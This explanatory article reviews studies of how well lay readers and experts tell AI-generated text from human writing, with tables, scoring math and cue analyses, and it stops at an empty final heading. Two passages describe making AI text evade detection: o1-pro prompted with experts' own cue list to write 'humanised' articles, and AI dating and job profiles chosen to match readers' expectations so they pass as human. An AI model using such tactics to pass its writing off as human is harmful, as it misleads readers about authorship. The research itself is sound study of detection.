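# How well humans can tell AI-generated text from human writing

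## How well do ordinary readers tell AI text from human writing?

Most people are not much better than chance at telling AI-generated text from human writing. In tests where half the texts come from an AI, readers with no special experience of AI writing usually score between about 50% and 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Some people who write and edit with AI a great deal do far better, but they are the exception.

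Language models such as GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude train on large amounts of writing and then generate new text, usually in response to an instruction. Researchers at first asked people to pick out machine-written passages to grade the models. This idea comes from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner could tell its answers from a person's. If readers cannot tell a model's news stories from a newspaper's, then in those readers' judgment the model writes as well as a journalist. The question now matters outside research too. Teachers want to know whether a student wrote an essay, admissions committees wonder the same about personal statements, and someone choosing a restaurant may be reading reviews that no diner wrote.

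How well people detect AI text depends much on who is reading. A lay reader is someone with no special experience of AI writing, often recruited online by researchers. An expert reader is someone who often writes or edits with language models, or who studies their output. Knowing a text's subject doesn't make someone an expert in this sense, so a surgeon who has refereed papers for twenty years is still a lay reader if she has little experience of AI writing.

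### How researchers keep score

In a single-text test, the judge sees one text and says whether a human or an AI wrote it. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Chance accuracy is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% when half the texts are AI-generated.

Accuracy alone can flatter a judge. Someone who answers "human" every time scores 50% on a balanced set, and 90% on a set where only one text in ten is AI-generated, without having read a word. Researchers therefore also look at the true positive rate (TPR), the share of AI-generated texts that judges correctly call AI-generated, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of human-written texts that judges wrongly call AI-generated. If p is the proportion of AI-generated texts in the set, then

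accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR).

If a test set has equal numbers of human and AI texts, a judge who labels the same share of each as AI is right exactly 50% of the time.

In a paired test, readers see one human text and one AI text side by side and decide which is which. Guessing still scores 50% on average, but readers with any real ability score higher than they would on single texts, so the two kinds of result aren't directly comparable. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of judgments under uncertainty, provides a way to convert between them.

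Suppose that a judge's impression of how machine-like each text is can be placed on a number line. Impressions of human texts form a bell curve centred on 0. Impressions of AI texts form another of the same width (hence the name "equal-variance model"), centred on a point called d′, or "d-prime". The unit is the standard deviation of each curve, so d′ measures how far apart the two kinds of text look to this judge. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the judge can't tell the two kinds apart. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

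For single texts, an unbiased judge sets a cutoff at d′/2, halfway between the two centres, and answers "AI" to everything above it. AI and human texts each land on the correct side with probability Φ(d′/2), so that is the judge's accuracy. Given a pair, the judge picks the text that seems more machine-like. The difference between the two impressions, AI minus human, averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent impressions add. The judge is right when this difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2). Since √2 is smaller than 2, accuracy is higher on pairs.

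A judge who gets 75% of pairs right has a d′ of about 0.95, since Φ(0.674) is 0.75 and d′ is 0.674 × √2. On single texts the same judge would score Φ(0.95/2), or about 68%. The same calculation converts 90% on pairs to 82% on single texts, and 60% to 57%. Real readers fit the model only roughly, and bias widens the gap between the two scores. A habit of answering "human" doesn't affect accuracy on pairs, where one text has to be the machine's, but it lowers accuracy on single texts. If the 68% judge set the threshold for answering "AI" half a standard deviation too high, accuracy would fall to about 66%.

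### Crowdworkers against GPT-2 and GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, ran a large single-text test when GPT-3 was new. They paid 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, $1.25 each to judge five passages. Each participant saw one kind of text (stories, news or recipes), with human passages mixed with passages from either OpenAI's GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3.

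The human stories came from a Reddit writing forum and all began "Once upon a time". The news came from 15 local American papers, and the recipes from a collection that other researchers had gathered from the web. To produce the machine versions, the team gave the model three human examples of the genre and then a starting point: "Once upon a time", a real article's headline and first sentence, or a dish's name and ingredients. They cut every text at the first sentence ending after 100 words, so each was about a paragraph long. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and had to explain their answers. The researchers excluded participants whose explanations were copied, vague or irrelevant, 445 of them across all the experiments, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the result.

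Readers correctly judged whether a text was written by a human or a machine 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure is based on 1,950 judgments, so its margin of error is roughly two percentage points either way. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Participants were about equally confident with both models, marking about half of their answers "definitely".

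The paper's results table also shows how participants went wrong. Averaged over the three genres, they called about 36% of the GPT-3 texts machine-written. They gave the same answer for about 35% of all the texts they saw, and since half of those were human, the false positive rate must also be about 35%. Those two rates give an accuracy of about 50%. Participants answered "human" nearly two times in three, whether a person or GPT-3 had written the text. For GPT-2, the same arithmetic gives a true positive rate of about 48% and a false positive rate of 32%, so those readers could tell the difference to some extent.

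There was also little agreement among the readers. Clark and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when judges agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than random answers would. For GPT-3 text, alpha was between 0.00 and 0.05. If many of the readers had relied on the same useful sign, they would have tended to suspect the same texts.

The experiment cannot show whether a few of the 780 readers were good at the task, because each judged only five texts. Someone guessing blindly would get four or five right almost one time in five, so a high individual score is very weak evidence of skill.

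The readers' written explanations offer some insight into why they failed. The researchers sorted 150 of them by cue, meaning any feature of a text that a reader takes as a sign of its author. Nearly half of the cues (47%) concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone. A quarter concerned content, and the rest were beliefs about what machines can and cannot do. Readers cited spelling mistakes, formality and clarity both as proof of a human and as proof of a machine. "Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up", one of them wrote. Another decided that a person must have invented a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written the text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman later measured mistaken cues of this kind in experiments where people were right 50–52% of the time, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

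### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues also tested whether brief training would help readers look for better clues. They recruited another 1,170 people and split them among three kinds of training. The "instructions" group read a short note advising them to watch for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. The "examples" group did three practice rounds, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. The "comparison" group practised on three pairs of texts, each with one human and one machine text from the same prompt, and picked out the machine's. All three groups then took the GPT-3 test, judging five texts one at a time, as before.

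| Training | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% | 53% |

The paper gives the overall accuracies. The other columns are averages over the three genres, with the false positive rates worked out as before.

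Only the examples training beat no training by a statistically significant margin, and only with all genres combined. Accuracy rose by about nine points on stories, six on recipes and two on news. The rates in the middle of the table are more informative than the accuracies. After the comparison training, people caught half of the GPT-3 texts, compared with about a third for untrained readers, but they also labeled 45% of the human texts as machine-written. They had mostly become more willing to answer "machine". The examples group did get slightly better at telling the two apart, but its confidence grew much more than its accuracy. Its "definitely" answers rose by about 14 percentage points and its accuracy by five.

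The training changed what people looked at more than how well they did. In a sample of 150 comments from the examples group, half of the cues concerned content, double the earlier share, while the share concerning form fell from 47% to about a third. Remarks about the limits of machines also became rarer. The researchers thought this was a better way to read, since GPT-3's faults lay more in what it wrote than in its grammar, but agreement between readers stayed low. They had also planned a fourth training, in which people would rewrite the machine's text to make it sound more human, but fewer than 30% of the recruits stayed with it, and the team dropped it.

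Clark and colleagues drew advice from this for other researchers, who at the time often treated human ratings as the gold standard for judging a model's writing. If a rater believes that computers cannot spell, a rating of "humanlike" reflects that belief more than the quality of the model. The team advised researchers who must use small batches of crowdworkers to train them with examples, ask them the reasons for their ratings, and publish the instructions they received. They thought it would be better still to ask whether a text is useful instead of whether it seems human, and pointed to a test in which people rate a model by how helpful its advice is.

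### Lay accuracy in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3 is now a very old model, and the readers tested on its text had seen little AI writing. Models have since become better writers and the public has had years of practice with chatbots, but readers' scores have changed surprisingly little.

*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable of the broad recent results. Its 214 participants judged 500 texts from ten genres, half of them AI-generated. Accuracy was about 59% over the 7,943 judgments that passed quality checks, which is clearly better than guessing and equivalent to about 63% on pairs if the judges were unbiased. Participants found factual and tightly structured formats easier than more complex genres, and their scores also varied with the model that wrote the text. They still leaned slightly towards answering "human". Practice made almost no difference,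 with a learning effect of 0.1–0.2%.

An average accuracy of 59% could mean that every reader does slightly better than chance, or that four in five are guessing while the fifth gets 95% right. Some readers are highly accurate, so the average is not a limit on what an individual can do.

Other recent tests found lower accuracy. Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 participants and found no reliable difference between ratings of human writing and ratings of any of six models' output. In Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg's *Bot or not* (2026), published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, 905 adults read one human-written and one AI-generated story and guessed the origin of each, but did no better than chance. Those who scored higher tended to report knowing more about AI, but not more about literature.

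*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) systematically reviews 30 studies of text, images and voice from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance, and in six they concluded that people could. The rest took no clear position. Ramos drew 34 estimates of accuracy from these studies, 24 of them for text. Only two of the text estimates were clearly above 50%, and one, from a study of social media accounts, was clearly below it. People did better with voices, scoring above chance in all three voice studies.

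In one of the two successes with text, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time. The other was a small study of conversation in which the participants were 21 women. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Nearly every laboratory test resembles the first condition, because asking readers whether AI wrote a text puts them on their guard. Someone reading applications without suspicion may well do worse than the published figures.

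The studies in the review offer little evidence that short passages or readers' unfamiliarity with the subject explain the low scores. Twenty experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words from their own field and got 54% right. Seventeen readers from medical school admissions got 56% right on personal statements. Ramos puts the average across the studies of application statements, essays and academic papers at 58%, weighted by the number of judges, which is very close to the figure from *TURING*.

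The count of two in 24 makes readers look somewhat worse than they are. Ramos counts a score as clearly above chance only if its 95% confidence interval excludes 50%. The interval is based on the number of raters, not the number of judgments they made, which makes it wider. This is cautious, since one person's judgments are not independent of each other, but it means that a small panel can hardly ever meet this criterion. In one study, 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. The paper describes this as slightly better than chance, but the review does not count it as clearly above chance.

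The intervals are widest for panels of two. Two expert poets both identified the AI-generated poem they were shown, but with two observations the interval runs from about 34% to 100%. That caution seems fair, since they judged only one poem. Such a wide interval is harder to defend for the two raters who picked out AI-generated personal statements for a physical therapy programme with 97% and 99% accuracy and agreed almost perfectly. If they had judged, say, 50 statements each and got 98 of the 100 right, an interval based on judgments would have started at about 93%. Ramos lists the study among the six whose researchers concluded that people could beat chance, but with only two raters its interval is too wide to place it with the two text estimates clearly above 50%.

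## Why do readers guess wrong, and does feedback help?

Lay readers may do badly because AI text contains no usable cues, or because they miss the usable cues and rely on the wrong ones. Training could help only in the second case, where readers can in principle unlearn their mistaken ideas about AI writing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) tested both explanations in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* and found strong signs of mistaken ideas. Their study dates from the GPT-3 period, so the particular cues they identified may not hold for newer models.

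### Six experiments with online profiles

Jakesch and colleagues used self-descriptions from online profiles because people often rely on little else when deciding whom to date, hire or stay with. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read profiles from a pool of 7,600, some real and some AI-generated. The three main experiments covered hosts on Airbnb, members of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru.com. For each site, the team fine-tuned a language model, training it further on tens of thousands of real profiles so that it would imitate them. GPT-2 produced the host profiles and a version of GPT-3 produced the others. Each profile was 30 to 90 words long.

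Participants saw 12 or 16 profiles one at a time, half of them AI-generated, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". They chose one of the two "human" answers 54% of the time. The researchers counted every other answer, including "not sure", as suspicion, and got similar results when they used the full scale.

Accuracy in the three experiments was between 50% and 52%. In the dating experiment, the team offered half of the participants a $3 bonus, more than double the basic fee of $1.40, if they got at least nine of the 12 profiles right. Those participants scored 51.6%. In the job experiment, half of the participants learned after every answer whether it was right, and they scored 51.2%. Neither group did better than the participants without the bonus or feedback. Participants over 50 scored 53%, compared with 51% for younger ones,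 and technical knowledge made no difference.

### Shared mistakes

The answers weren't random, however, because readers tended to suspect the same profiles. Jakesch and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often pairs of judges agree with how often they would agree by chance. If P is the observed share of agreeing pairs and C is the share expected by chance, then

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

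Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. In this study it was 0.07. Since 54% of answers were "human" and 46% were not, two people who ignored the text would agree about 50% of the time (0.54² + 0.46²). A kappa of 0.07 means that the study's readers agreed about 54% of the time. This agreement is weak, not much stronger than Clark and colleagues found for GPT-3 text, but over tens of thousands of judgments it is far too much to be a coincidence. Something in the profiles swayed readers in the same direction, and since their accuracy was close to chance, it had little to do with whether a human or an AI wrote them.

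To find out what it was, the team first asked participants to explain one of their judgments. In a sample of 800 explanations, 40% concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. Like Clark and colleagues' readers, some took grammatical errors as a sign of a poor AI and others as a sign of a fallible human. But people don't always know why they made a judgment, so the researchers used the explanations only as a starting point. They drew up about 180 measurable features of the profiles, such as the number of words about family. Software could not reliably detect nonsense, repetition or grammatical errors, so the team paid another 1,300 people to label profiles for these.

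After narrowing the list to 15 features, the researchers fitted two logistic regressions, one predicting whether a reader would suspect AI and the other predicting whether AI had written the profile. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the other features stay the same. The result is an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature raises the odds and below 1 if it lowers them. A cue is valid if it moves the odds of both outcomes in the same direction.

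| Feature of the profile | Odds ratio: reader suspects AI | Odds ratio: AI wrote it | As a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 | Valid |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Valid |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | Valid |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Backwards |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Backwards |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Backwards |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Backwards |
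| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | Uninformative |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | Uninformative |

Grammatical errors, long words and unusual word combinations made readers suspect AI, although all three were more common in human profiles. Readers trusted profiles that used "I" or mentioned a spouse or children, but these features were about equally common in human and AI profiles. Readers responded far too little to repetition, which raised the odds that they suspected AI by 8% and the odds that AI had written the profile by 47%.

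None of these features had a large effect on readers. An 8% rise in the odds turns a 46% chance of suspicion into a 48% chance. On profiles held back for testing, the features together predicted a reader's answer correctly 57.6% of the time. Shared mistakes therefore explain some of why individual readers said "AI" or "human", but leave much unexplained.

### Evidence that the texts held usable cues

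The 1,300 labellers judged only whether a profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They called 13.6% of AI profiles nonsensical and 12.7% repetitive, compared with 9.6% and 7.1% of human profiles. Jakesch and colleagues then tried a rule that classed a profile as AI-generated if at least one in three of its labellers had found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, while participants who judged authorship directly were right 51.7% of the time. The profiles therefore contained signs of AI authorship that people could see but did not use well.

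The comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because two or three people had labelled each profile. Adding the rates for the two labels together, a single labeller would have flagged at most about 26% of AI profiles and 17% of human ones. Someone who relied on those flags alone would have been right about 55% of the time, which is a more realistic estimate of what an individual participant could have achieved by ignoring the misleading cues. The gain is modest, but there would be none if the texts had no usable cues.

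The three remaining experiments tested whether AI text could mislead readers by matching their expectations. The team selected AI profiles that matched those expectations and showed them to new participants, mixed with ordinary AI profiles and real ones. Readers judged the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people and 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles. For selected job profiles, the figure was 71%. If readers had been guessing at random, the selection would have made no difference. A model needs no special ability to include a detail such as a mention of family. Jakesch and colleagues call the selected profiles "more human than human" and take their success as a sign of human vulnerability, not of greater machine intelligence.

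### An accent for machines

Jakesch and colleagues doubted that education would improve readers' intuition much, partly because new models could make what they had learned obsolete. They proposed giving AI systems a recognisable "accent", a manner of writing that people intuitively connect with machines, and having them avoid the informal and colloquial language that people wrongly take as a sign of human writing. Readers could then recognise AI text without a disclosure notice. The researchers saw this as an advantage because people largely ignore such notices and it would be absurd to attach one to every autocorrected message. According to Stanford HAI, Hancock compared the idea to recognising where someone comes from by their speech, and suggested that developers might combine an accent with watermarking, a technical way of marking AI output.

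An accent would work only if developers cooperated. A company could give its chatbot one, but someone running a fake dating profile would choose a model without an accent or train it away, as the researchers trained GPT-2 to sound like an Airbnb host. An accent would therefore mostly identify text from people who weren't trying to hide that AI wrote it.

Later models nevertheless have distinctive writing habits. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compares human texts with texts that GPT-4o and versions of Meta's Llama 3 produced from the same prompts, and finds systematic differences in grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. The differences persist in larger models and are greater in models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI*, present participle clauses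 (such as "leaning on his agility") appeared in the models' writing at two to five times the human rate. In news writing, the gap seems to be widening. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models from 2025 use less varied vocabulary and grammar than older models or professional journalists.

A difference that software can measure over thousands of texts may be hard for a reader to notice in a single paragraph. If people use a construction once in 300 words and a model uses it three times, many 100-word samples from either will contain it once or not at all. But these findings make it unlikely that lay readers fail to tell human and AI writing apart today because the two have become the same.

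### Old beliefs about new models

Readers' beliefs about how AI writes have changed less than the models have. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants still inferred authorship from typos, conversational tone and emotional language. Readers in *A moral Turing test* still relied on first-person language, although they detected AI-generated moral judgments at above-chance rates, even after the researchers had made the judgments sound more human.

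Readers also rely on newer popular beliefs about AI, such as that it overuses em dashes or avoids swearing. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) collected readers' reasons for guessing whether a person or a machine had translated a piece of fiction. Of the guesses based on such beliefs, five were right and five were wrong. Guesses based on voice and emotional tone did worse, with two right and five wrong, because readers found the human translation "flat" and "mechanical" and took it for the machine's. These numbers are very small, but they give no reason to think that popular tips work.

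The same cue can also help with one text and mislead with the next. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) showed 252 British participants replies to medical questions, written either by doctors on Reddit or by GPT-3.5. Each person judged three replies, all about back pain or all about diabetes. Accuracy was about 67% for back pain and 47% for diabetes. Many participants expected a human reply to show feeling, and 29 remarked on emotion in the AI's diabetes replies, compared with one for back pain. Each condition had only three questions, so the difference may reflect those particular replies more than the subject. Neither personal experience of the condition nor training improved accuracy. For the training, half of the participants judged three practice replies, learned whether they had been right and saw notes on what to look for.

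### Feedback on 17 pairs of texts

Longer practice produced a better result in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 254 native speakers of Czech, mostly young and university-educated, 17 pairs of texts each, with about 100 words per text. To make the pairs, they had GPT-4o continue the openings of human texts from many genres. Participants saw part of GPT-4o's continuation beside part of the real one and said which was easier to read, which was human and how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the correct answer after every pair, with both texts labelled. The researchers never told them what to look for.

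Participants without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and those with feedback 65.1%. Under the equal-variance model, these scores correspond to about 54% and 61% on single texts. The 65.1% includes the early pairs, when participants had learned little. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair in the feedback group but did not improve in the other group. A steady rise at that rate, averaging 65%, would take accuracy from roughly 55% at the start to 75% at the end. The actual scores fluctuated a good deal, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half of the session.

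Participants in the study found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of the pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was human. They also expected AI to write in a stiff, carefully prepared style, like an official document. This expectation helped them when GPT-4o wrote that way and the person did not, but misled them when the styles were reversed. Feedback weakened both beliefs but did not remove the one about readability.

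Several people who got no feedback were wrong on most of their pairs. Luck may explain some of these scores, but someone who consistently picks the wrong text can evidently tell the two apart and is swapping the labels. Milička and colleagues thought this didn't happen in the feedback group because people there soon abandoned strategies that kept failing.

When people without feedback gave the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time, their worst result at any confidence level. People with feedback were usually right when they were very sure. On average, they were no more confident than the group without feedback, whereas the people Clark and colleagues had trained with examples were more confident than those without training.

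### Why did feedback fail in the earlier study?

Jakesch and colleagues also told people immediately whether they were right, and it made no difference. Neither experiment was designed to explain the discrepancy, so any explanation is conjecture, though some are more plausible than others.

The amount of practice may explain the different results. Participants in the job experiment got feedback on 12 profiles, while the Czech participants saw 34 texts in scored pairs and pulled ahead reliably only after about half of them. People judging profiles may have stopped before they had learned anything. Shulman and colleagues used even fewer examples, with only three practice replies.

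Readers probably also learn more from pairs. A reader who is told that a single profile was AI-generated still has to work out which features indicated that, and may pick the wrong ones. With two labelled texts on the same subject, one human and one AI-generated, the reader can rule out the features they share.

GPT-4o's writing may have had more recognizable habits. Jakesch and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the kind of profile it had to imitate, whereas Milička and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned chatbot a general request to match the style. They also set it to choose the most probable next word every time, which tends to make writing more uniform and its habits easier to learn. GPT-4o may also write less naturally in Czech than in English, since it has seen much less Czech. Genre is a weaker explanation, because the Czech texts were far more varied than the profiles, which should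 have made learning harder.

Motivation may also have played a part. Participants recruited through Prolific, the online platform that supplied readers for the dating and job experiments, spent a median of 14 seconds on each profile. Many of the Czech participants were volunteers interested in language experiments, and the researchers excluded 33 people for failing attention checks. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students play a game in which they tried to find where a passage switched from human to machine text, mostly written by GPT-2. Some passages never switched, and everyone saw the answer after each round. Students who received course credit just for playing did not improve, but those who had a detailed guide and whose credit depended on their score did. Since a bonus alone did not help readers of the dating profiles, the guide may have mattered more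 than the incentive, or the combination may have mattered.

Milička and colleagues tested people on one model in one sitting, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasts or carries over to a different model. Everyday exposure did not seem to replace feedback, since participants who often used language models were no more accurate than those who rarely did. But the question about their usage covered any kind of use, including looking things up. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) studied people who used the models specifically to write, and found that they were highly accurate without any training. These people relied heavily on particular words, but also on subtler features of a text.

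## Who can reliably recognise AI text?

Some expert readers recognise AI text with very few mistakes, at least when it comes from the chatbots of 2024. The best evidence comes from Russell and colleagues, who hired five freelancers, most of them editors, writers or proofreaders, to judge 300 articles. The panel's majority vote was right on 299. But the researchers chose these five by testing people and keeping those who did well, so the result is evidence that such readers exist, but much weaker evidence of how well frequent users of AI can usually do.

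### Five readers and 300 articles

The articles were English non-fiction, nearly all under 1,000 words. Half came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times*, *National Geographic* and *Reader's Digest*. The team had a language model write its own version of each of these articles from the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length. Readers saw the articles one at a time, in random order and without titles. They had a week for each batch of 60 and received no feedback on whether they were right. For each article, they judged whether a human or an AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and explained their decision in a paragraph.

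Each of the five rounds used new articles, half of them AI-generated. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in round 1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them in round 2. In round 3, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. Round 4 used o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study that reasons at length before it answers. Round 5 used humanised text, meaning AI-generated text prompted or altered to read as if a person wrote it. To produce it, the team paid the experts to list the cues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader using the guidebook.

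Four lay readers also judged the round 1 articles. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged just over half of the human ones, so their accuracy was about 52%. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, but their average confidence was only a little higher, at 4.39.

The table gives each expert's true positive rate, with the false positive rate in brackets, in percent. The last column combines the two rates for rounds 2 to 5.

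| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised | Accuracy, rounds 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) | 95 |
| Annotator 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) | 85 |
| Annotator 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) | 76 |
| Annotator 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 |
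| Annotator 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 96 |
| Majority vote | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) | 99.6 |

Annotator 3 made only two mistakes in rounds 2 and 3, but then caught just 16.7% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanised ones. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of human writing, and o1-pro used both. Annotator 2 had trouble with Claude, missing six of its articles and wrongly flagging nine written by people. This reader relied heavily on words that AI overuses, but had never used Claude, which overuses different ones. Unfamiliarity with Claude alone doesn't explain these mistakes, though, because three other experts who hadn't used it caught at least 96.7% of its articles.

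The vote covered for these lapses because the readers mostly made different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

The five experts averaged about 90% accuracy in rounds 2 to 5. If their mistakes had been independent, their majority vote would have been wrong on about two of the 240 articles. It was wrong on one, an o1-pro article about the search for a hidden planet. Voting would do little for lay readers, because five independent judges who are each 52% accurate reach only 54% together, and because lay readers tend to make the same mistakes, as Jakesch and colleagues found.

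### What the experts noticed

The experts wrote 1,500 explanations, which GPT-4o sorted into categories that the researchers had drawn up. These were the most common.

| Cue | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Stock patterns such as "not only ... but also", and lists of exactly three |
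| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Perfect grammar, with few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, predictable writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike, and like the article itself |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

Many explanations mention several cues, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares count explanations of wrong verdicts as well as right ones, and they measure how often a cue was mentioned, not how much it helped.

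The lay readers paid attention to some of the same features but misread them. They suspected AI whenever they saw a fancy or uncommon word, while the experts knew which words the models overused. They thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, but people actually make more mistakes. They also attributed neutral writing to AI, which led to many false accusations because newspaper articles are usually neutral in tone.

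The experts favoured different cues, which helps explain why they rarely misjudged the same article. Only Annotator 1 noticed that the models kept reusing names. Someone named Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. Annotator 4 concentrated on how an article flowed and how specific its details were, and Annotator 5 on whether the quotations sounded natural. The three readers who missed the hidden-planet article had looked mainly at vocabulary and sentence structure.

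Paraphrasing didn't remove the cues. Experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations of paraphrased articles, compared with about 70% for ordinary GPT-4o articles, perhaps because the model added more of its usual words as it paraphrased. Humanising the articles worked better. The experts relied less on vocabulary and gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating. But humanising also introduced new cues. For instance, the humanised articles often quoted real people but called them "Dr." or "Prof." much more often than journalists do.

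Vocabulary was the experts' best cue, but it was also a common source of false positives. When they mistook a human-written article for AI text, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, usually because the journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

Outside experiments, people who deal with a lot of AI text also disagree about which cues identify it. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) finds that in 11,882 cases where English Wikipedia editors flagged text as AI-generated, their reasons varied and often contradicted each other. A growing share of editors named no feature of the text and cited only a community noticeboard. The study doesn't establish how often the editors were right.

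### How the researchers found their experts

Russell and colleagues first ran a pilot test with five freelancers. One, who edited AI-generated text every day, scored almost perfectly, and the other four became the lay group. To find more people like the top scorer, the team recruited ten native English speakers who used language models frequently, had edited AI-generated text and had a professional background in writing or editing. These ten first judged five articles that at least three of the pilot readers had got wrong. Five of the ten recruits got at least four right and went on to the rest of the round 1 articles, where the pass mark was 54 out of 60. Four passed and joined the top scorer from the pilot to form the panel.

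Six of the ten recruits with the right background failed to qualify. Some of the six may still be good judges, because the screening test had only five articles and they were unusually hard. A reader who gets 80% of such articles right would fail the test about one time in four. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that most people who write with AI can reliably spot AI text.

Round 1 was part of the selection, so high scores there were guaranteed, and only rounds 2 to 5 are a fair test of the five annotators. If they had been selected by luck, their scores should have dropped as soon as they saw new articles. They averaged 95% in round 1, 92% in round 2 and 95% in round 3, then 88% with o1-pro and 83% with the humanised articles. The selection evidently found people with real skill, but it didn't predict who would cope with a new model. Annotator 3 qualified with 54 correct answers,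 and Annotator 4, who made the fewest mistakes afterwards, qualified with 55.

It is less clear where the skill comes from. One of the lay readers used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily but worked in finance and operations. The other three worked with text, one as a writer and another as a copywriter and tutor, but had used AI only a few times or never. In this very small group, neither daily use nor a writing job was enough to give someone the skill. Milička and colleagues likewise found that frequent users of language models were no more accurate than others. Editing AI text may teach people to recognise it, or people with an ear for style may be more likely to take up that work. To find out, researchers would have to test people before they start editing AI text and again some months later.

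A test of translators also suggests that a career working with language isn't enough to make someone reliable at recognising AI text. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (Farrell, 2026), 68 translators rated three Italian short stories of about 1,300 to 1,800 words from 0 (human) to 10 (machine). One was by Alberto Moravia, published in 1954, and GPT-4o wrote the other two, one of them in the style of the thriller writer Giorgio Faletti. Eleven translators clearly separated Moravia's story from the AI stories, while nine separated them just as clearly but rated Moravia's as machine-written and the AI stories as human. Years of experience made no difference.

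Farrell argues that the 11 who identified the stories correctly had real analytical skill, since by his calculation so many would succeed by luck only about 2.5% of the time. The nine who had them the wrong way round make this less convincing. If 20 people each tossed a coin to decide which way round to put the stories, at least 11 would be right about 41% of the time. Farrell also made the test deliberately hard by choosing the two AI stories that students had most often mistaken for human writing in an earlier study.

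### Language researchers in nine languages

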